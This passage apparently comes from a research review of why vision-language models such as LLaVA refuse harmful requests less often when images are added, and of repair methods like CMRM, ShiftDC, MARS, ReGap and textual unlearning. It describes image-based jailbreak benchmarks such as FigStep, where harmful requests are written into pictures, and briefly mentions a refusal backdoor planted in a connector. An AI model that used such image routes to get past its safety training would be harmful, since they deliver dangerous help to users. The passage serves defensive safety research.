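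Whether a repair works can also depend on where the harmful content is. If a harmful request is written in the prompt beside an irrelevant picture, the model only has to treat the text as it would without the picture. If the harm is in the picture, the model has to recognise it there.

### Finding the layers that refuse

Xu and colleagues, who found that models describe pictures of subjects they avoid in text, also looked for the layers responsible for refusing. They gave each model toxic text, with an instruction to apologise and decline if the input was toxic. They then applied the logit lens at every layer and compared each readout with the one before:

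D_j(w) = log(P_j(w) / P_{j−1}(w))

Here P_j(w) is the probability of the word w at layer j. If "sorry" rises from 0.1% at one layer to 5% at the next, D is ln 50, or about 3.9. Xu and colleagues counted the refusal as starting at the first layer where a word like "sorry" rises more than any other word in the vocabulary.

Attention to the toxic words also peaked around these layers. Hiding the toxic words from five layers at a time reduced refusals most when the five included the layers already identified. This is good evidence that particular layers matter for refusing toxic text.

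For images, they compared the average vector of the image tokens with the average vector of a matching caption. At the refusal layers, the cosine similarity was far below the score that a CLIP model gives the same pairs. That comparison is weak because cosines from two different models have no common scale. Their intervention is more informative. When they added the caption's average vector to every image token at a chosen group of layers, the model avoided toxic descriptions more often, especially when those were the refusal layers.

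Xu and colleagues conclude that images fail to trigger refusals because they are poorly aligned with text. But the caption's vector also carries the caption's meaning, so the model may be reacting to the word "gun" rather than to the image's new position. Adding the average vector of unrelated, harmless captions instead would test which explanation is right. If the model then refused pictures of guns but not of dogs, the change in position alone would be enough to restore refusal.

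The proposed repair, TGA, builds the alignment in during training. It uses LLaVA's two stages and data, but trains every part of the model in the second stage. An extra loss pulls the image's average vector towards that of a generated caption at every layer. The trained model avoided toxic descriptions of guns 30.83% of the time, compared with 1.95% for LLaVA-1.6, which has the same language model but different training data. For bloody images, the rate was 9.48% compared with 0.56%. Scores on general visual benchmarks stayed about the same, although these benchmarks contain few of the harmless but sensitive pictures that would reveal false refusals.

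TGA also adds a retrieved text to the prompt, from a collection that includes 5,000 toxic texts, so a picture of a gun may come with toxic words that could trigger the model's ordinary refusal of text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the retrieved texts did little for LLaVA-1.5, and TGA did better than LLaVA-1.5 even without them. The result supports alignment as a remedy, but it doesn't show that the connector caused the problem, because the language model's weights changed as well.

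### Subtracting the effect of an image

Liu and colleagues, who found that even a blank image suppresses refusals in LLaVA, tried to undo the effect while the model runs. Their method, CMRM, changes no weights. It corrects the vector for the prompt's last token at each layer:

h* = h_image + α(h_text − h_blank)

Here h_image is the vector for the request with its real image, h_text for the request alone, and h_blank for the request with a meaningless image. The difference in brackets reverses the shift that any image causes, and α sets the strength of the correction.

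Suppose the x-coordinate measures the tendency to refuse, the y-coordinate measures visual content, and the model refuses whenever x is above 2. A harmful request gives the vector (3, 1) without an image, (1, 2) with a blank image and (1.2, 4) with a photograph, so adding the photograph stops the refusal. The correction is the text-only vector minus the blank-image vector, or (3 − 1, 1 − 2) = (2, −1). Adding it to the photograph vector with α = 1 gives (3.2, 3). The model refuses again, but visual content falls from 4 to 3.

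A harmless question with a photograph starts at (−1, 4). The same correction with α = 1 moves it to (1, 3), and the model still answers. With α = 2 it moves to (3, 2), and the model wrongly refuses. Liu and colleagues likewise found that values of α above 1 sometimes made the model safer but its answers less useful.

On written requests paired with harmless images, CMRM cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 61.53% to 3.15%, close to the 1.91% for text alone. This version of CMRM computes the shift separately for each request, which takes extra passes through the model. Another version, which needs less computation, uses one shared direction per layer and cut the rate to 5.41%. Both versions lowered accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, by about two points.

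The language model could evidently still refuse, but the shift caused by the image was suppressing that ability. The effect doesn't seem to be confined to a few layers. In one comparison, correcting all 32 layers left an unsafe rate of 4.32%, while correcting only layers 5 to 24 left 16.94%.

CMRM does much worse when the harmful content is in the picture. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) applied it to a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested it on FigStep's pictures of harmful requests. Unsafe answers rose slightly, from 59.0% to 62.8%. This makes sense because CMRM derives its correction from the prompt with and without a blank image, and neither contains the harmful request.

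### Borrowing the caption's judgment

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that images make harmful requests look safer to the model. They trained linear classifiers on the internal vectors of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 to separate safe requests from unsafe ones. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time in the middle layers when captions replaced the images, but about 65% of the time with images. When a classifier was trained on text, it labelled as safe about 70% of the unsafe requests with images.

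Their correction, ShiftDC, first has the model write a caption of the image. It then compares the vector for the image with the vector for the caption and removes the difference only along a safety direction s, which runs from the average unsafe text request to the average safe one:

ĥ = h_image − ((h_image − h_caption) · s / ‖s‖²) s

In the example above, s runs along the x-axis. If the request with a caption gives (3, 2), the image version moves from (1.2, 4) to (3, 4). This restores the refusal and leaves the visual content at 4.

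ShiftDC cut the success rate of the FigStep attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 62.4% to 8.5%. On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests conveyed through images, it cut the rate for pictures of text from 69.3% to 39.7%. Any answer without a standard refusal phrase was counted as harmful, so these rates probably overstate the remaining harm. The score on MM-Vet, a general test, was almost unchanged at 30.4. On three sets of ordinary questions, false alarms rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. The main drawback is that the model takes longer to answer, because it must write a caption first.

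Taking the dot product of both sides with s gives ĥ · s = h_caption · s, so the caption alone sets the corrected vector's position along the safety direction. The caption also puts the hidden request into words, which explains why ShiftDC works on FigStep and CMRM doesn't. ShiftDC's success shows that LLaVA can read these pictures well enough to describe them, and that its text refusals work on the description. This strongly supports the view that the model understands the image but fails to refuse. It is less clear from this experiment whether the visual tokens themselves contain a usable signal of harm.

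### Refusal directions in newer models

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* tests for that signal without captions. It computes a refusal direction from text alone, by subtracting the average vector for accepted requests from the average for refused ones, and then examines where images fall along that direction.

In Gemma 3, the vectors for safe and unsafe images both pointed strongly towards refusal. This is the opposite of the shift in LLaVA, so an image doesn't always make a request look safer. The researchers removed this shared offset by subtracting the average vector for randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content. Unsafe images then moved towards the refused texts and safe ones towards the accepted texts. The image vectors had therefore already contained information about harm, which a text direction could detect once the offset was removed.

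Their method, MARS, applies this re-centring and pushes a vector further towards refusal only if it already points that way. It steers one layer, chosen without harmful images, and changes no weights. The table shows how often five models refused to caption images, along with their accuracy on MMMU-Pro.

| Model | Unsafe images refused, before → after | Safe images refused, before → after | MMMU-Pro, before → after |
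|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 26.5 → 26.6 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 34.8 → 34.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 36.5 → 36.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 39.3 → 39.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 35.6 → 24.5 |

Re-centring is essential, because without it Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images. The side effects also differ by model. InternVL3.5 kept its exam score but refused a tenth of the safe images, while Qwen3.5 refused almost no safe images but lost 11 points on the exam. A developer who measured only refusals or only exam scores would therefore miss one of these problems.

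These results give each explanation part of the credit. There is a gap, in the form of an offset that all images share. But the content survives it, so the connector must have passed on enough information for a refusal. (The task is captioning, so, as in Xu and colleagues' tests, a refusal isn't always the right response.)

A refusal direction may also mix several reasons for declining. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) builds a refusal direction from harmless questions that the image can't answer, and treats safety refusals of such questions as spillover from the instructions. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) uses answered and unanswered visual questions to find a direction in Qwen3-VL, then strengthens or suppresses it while the model runs. Steering towards refusal could therefore make a model decline ordinary questions about images for reasons unrelated to harm.

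### Neurons that respond to text

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models released in 2025 and 2026. They combined harmful, harmless and neutral questions with different kinds of images to separate the effect of the question from that of the image.

The blank-image effect, so strong in LLaVA, had mostly disappeared. For harmful written requests, adding a blank image lowered refusals by at most 7.4 percentage points, and in three models it raised them. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, refused 97.0% without an image and 98.5% with a blank one. Even a harmful image lowered refusals by at most 13.8 points. If visual tokens outside the text region were enough on their own to disable refusals, these models should have shown the effect too. Either their developers have reduced the gap, or safety training now covers it.

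Harm in the image itself remained a problem. The researchers paired images with a neutral request for the steps to carry out the activity shown. When the harmful content appeared as written words in the image, the models refused between 61.7% and 100% of the time, compared with between 10.4% and 93.4% for harmful pictures without the words. InternVL3.5-8B refused 89.2% of the time with words and 57.8% with pictures.

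Both kinds of image pass through the same connector, so the connector can deliver content that triggers a refusal. Li and colleagues infer that refusal depends on how much text the model can read in the image. The two kinds aren't quite comparable, though, because the purpose of a request is explicit in writing but may only be implied in a picture.

To find the neurons involved, they replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average over safe requests and measured the drop in the probability of starting a refusal. They compared each drop with those for 300 control neurons. They then switched off the neurons they had found and repeated the search to find any backup neurons that had taken over.

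For text, the search found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Switching them off lowered refusals of harmful text by 9 to 33 points. The same search on images found between 0 and 9 neurons, and switching those off had no consistent effect. A separate analysis captured text safety in about 5 directions but needed at least 50 directions for images.

The small number of neurons found for images suggests that most refusals run through a pathway tuned to text. The models may still detect harmful images through a mechanism spread across many neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss. The imbalance also appears in four models released as natively multimodal, whose developers didn't simply attach an encoder to a finished language model, so a connector added late can't be the only cause.

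### Training the connector to narrow the gap

Yang and colleagues' method, ReGap, comes closest to the direct test of retraining the connector alone. They first compared five models and found that a larger gap between image and text vectors correlated with more unsafe answers, at 0.71. With only five models, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance nearly one time in five. Their next experiment is much better evidence.

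They repeated LLaVA's connector-only first stage and added a penalty to the usual captioning loss:

L = L_caption + α · average of ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

The average covers every pair of a visual token vₐ and a text token t_b from the same example. A visual token lowers the penalty most by moving to the mean of the text tokens. If the text tokens are at (0, 0) and (2, 0), their mean is (1, 0), whatever the picture shows. The penalty therefore pulls all the visual tokens in an example towards the same point, and only the captioning loss keeps them distinct.

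The second stage of training was the usual one. The table shows how often the model gave unsafe answers. HADES pairs harmful written prompts with images.

| Test | Ordinary connector | ReGap connector |
|---|---|---|
| HADES, generated images | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| HADES, perturbed images | 59.1% | 48.0% |
| HADES, photographs from the web | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures | 31.4% | 29.8% |
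| MM-SafetyBench, text in images | 30.4% | 25.9% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| FigStep | 59.0% | 58.8% |

When given the HADES prompts without images, the underlying language model answered 26.1% of them unsafely. Relative to that baseline, ReGap removed between 12% and 39% of the extra unsafe answers caused by adding an image. How developers train the connector therefore affects safety, but most of the increase remained, and FigStep worked as well as before. LLaVA complies with most FigStep requests, so it must be reading them, and narrowing the gap at the connector didn't make it refuse.

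ReGap did better on two other models. It cut unsafe answers to FigStep from 46.9% to 35.1% in ShareGPT4V, and the average on HADES from 54.4% to 30.1% in MiniGPT-4. Yang and colleagues trained both models on reduced data. The gap may matter more in some models than in others, and a connector that closed it completely might also help LLaVA more.

LLaVA's average score on ten general benchmarks fell from 49.6 to 48.5, with a larger drop on TextVQA, from 58.2 to 55.6. This suggests a small loss of visual detail. A model can look safer because it reads text in images less well, but that can't explain the gains here, because the FigStep results should then have improved the most, and they didn't. These benchmarks don't measure false refusals directly.

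Applying the penalty deeper in the language model worked less well. On the HADES photographs, the rate of unsafe answers was 52.0% with the penalty at the input, 63.2% at the first three layers and 63.5% at the last layer. Applying it during the second stage left the rate at 67%. Xu and colleagues aligned every layer successfully, but they matched each image to its own caption, which preserves the image's meaning better than pulling all tokens towards the average of the text.

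Much of the distance that ReGap removes may come from the large magnitude of LLaVA's visual tokens, since shrinking them lowers the penalty. A useful control would be a connector trained to produce shorter vectors without changing their direction.

ReGap also worked well with a more robust encoder. Replacing CLIP with the adversarially trained Sim-CLIP lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 50.4% to 44.2%, and ReGap alone lowered it to 44.8%. Using both lowered it to 33.5%, more than the two separate reductions combined. The rate on FigStep fell to 44.0%, although part of that drop could be because Sim-CLIP is worse at reading text.

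*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) blames the connector more firmly. In Qwen2-VL, visual tokens from successful attacks were less similar to a set of unsafe keywords than tokens from attacks that the model refused. But the paper measured this similarity through the layers of the language model, so the result doesn't isolate the connector. An image that only hints at harm would also be less similar to explicit keywords, whichever part of the model processed it. And a token that is far from the keywords may still be intelligible, since Krojer and colleagues found readable meanings in most visual tokens at every layer.

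### Unlearning harmful answers from text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) found in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* that training only the language model, on text alone, can greatly reduce harmful answers to requests with images. They froze the encoder and connector in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 and trained small matrices added to the language models.

Their method, textual unlearning, aims to make harmful answers to harmful prompts less likely and safe replies more likely, while keeping the model's output on ordinary questions close to the original. The table shows the percentage of answers that the safety classifier Llama Guard judged harmful. Jailbreak in Pieces combines a harmless prompt with an image that carries the harmful subject, and miniJailBreakV mixes several kinds of attack using images and text.

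| Model | Harmful text | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 16.22% | 75.69% | 37.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, after textual unlearning | 6.0% | 7.52% | 1.79% |
| LLaVA-1.6, original | 12.22% | 54.86% | 40.72% |
| LLaVA-1.6, after textual unlearning | 5.93% | 2.08% | 1.57% |

In these tests, the effect carried over to images almost completely. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQA v2 held steady, at 68.54% compared with 68.17% before. Its text answers got worse, with an automatic rating of how much people would like its answers to TruthfulQA questions falling from 0.49 to 0.31. For LLaVA-1.6, the rating fell from 1.25 to 1.2. Neither benchmark tests whether the models now refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

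Unlearning's success shows that refusal can be restored without repairing the connector. The original connector may still carry no clear signal of harm, because unlearning acts on the answer as well as the request. A model that has learned to avoid writing instructions for making drugs can stop after a few words, even if it didn't recognise the image as harmful. In one example, the unlearned model began to comply and then declined mid-sentence.

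Chakraborty and colleagues also conclude that using images in the training has no benefit, which goes further than their evidence. Their unlearning with images took more than six times as long and left a success rate of 28.47% for Jailbreak in Pieces on LLaVA-1.5. But its harmful examples came only from FigStep, a small dataset, so the range of harmful subjects changed along with the type of input. Ordinary fine-tuning on a broader set of image attacks reduced the rate to 7.86%, almost as low as textual unlearning did. The breadth of the data may matter more than whether it includes images.

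Xu and colleagues later compared TGA with an unlearned model. TGA avoided toxic descriptions of guns 30.83% of the time, and the unlearned model did so 21.42% of the time. They describe the unlearned model as an example of textual unlearning, but they call it Unlearn-FigS, the name Chakraborty and colleagues gave to the version trained on FigStep images. The comparison therefore doesn't show that aligning images with text works better than unlearning from text alone.

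Other kinds of training on text have transferred less well to images. The preference training described earlier cut MiniCPM-o's harmful answers to image requests by about a third, but barely changed those of a model built on Tulu 2. Unlearning may transfer better because it penalises harmful answers directly, but the studies also differ in their models, attacks and judges. A fair comparison would apply both methods to one model with the same harmful text.

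### Safety modules on the visual side

Liu, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models*, left LLaVA-1.5's connector unchanged and added a second one, a safety projector that extracts signs of risk from the encoder's output. Their system, SafeVLM, also adds trainable safety tokens, which join the visual tokens, and a safety head, which classifies the type and level of risk. Training first adjusts only these three modules and then only the language model. During use, SafeVLM can also add a written warning to the prompt based on the safety head's classification.

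GPT-4 scored the answers on RTVLM, a test of safety, privacy, fairness and resistance to misleading inputs. The average score rose from 6.39 to 8.18 out of 10, or to 8.26 when the researchers trained the language model through small added matrices. On a separate set of pornographic images, the score rose from 1.19 to 7.49. The score for questions about race, however, fell from 7.03 to 6.83 in the version without added matrices. The researchers report little effect on general abilities.

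The safety head identified the level of risk correctly in about 96% of cases using features from a frozen encoder, so the encoder supplies enough information to recognise these kinds of harm. SafeVLM's results don't establish that the original connector was discarding this information. A similar head trained on the original connector's output might do just as well, and the better answers may come from the second stage, which trained the language model to respond to the warning.

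*DAVSP* (2025) describes a much smaller change on the visual side, training a border of pixels around the image while leaving the model's weights unchanged. The gradients pass back through the whole model, as in an end-to-end attack, but the aim is safer answers. During use, the model receives each new image with the same border and a written safety prompt.

The border reaches the language model only through the existing encoder and connector. If it adds to the written prompt's effect, an ordinary connector can already transmit a visual signal that makes the model more cautious. The refusal backdoor described earlier doesn't prove this, because the attacker retrained the connector. With DAVSP, as with MARS and textual unlearning, the connector keeps its original weights.
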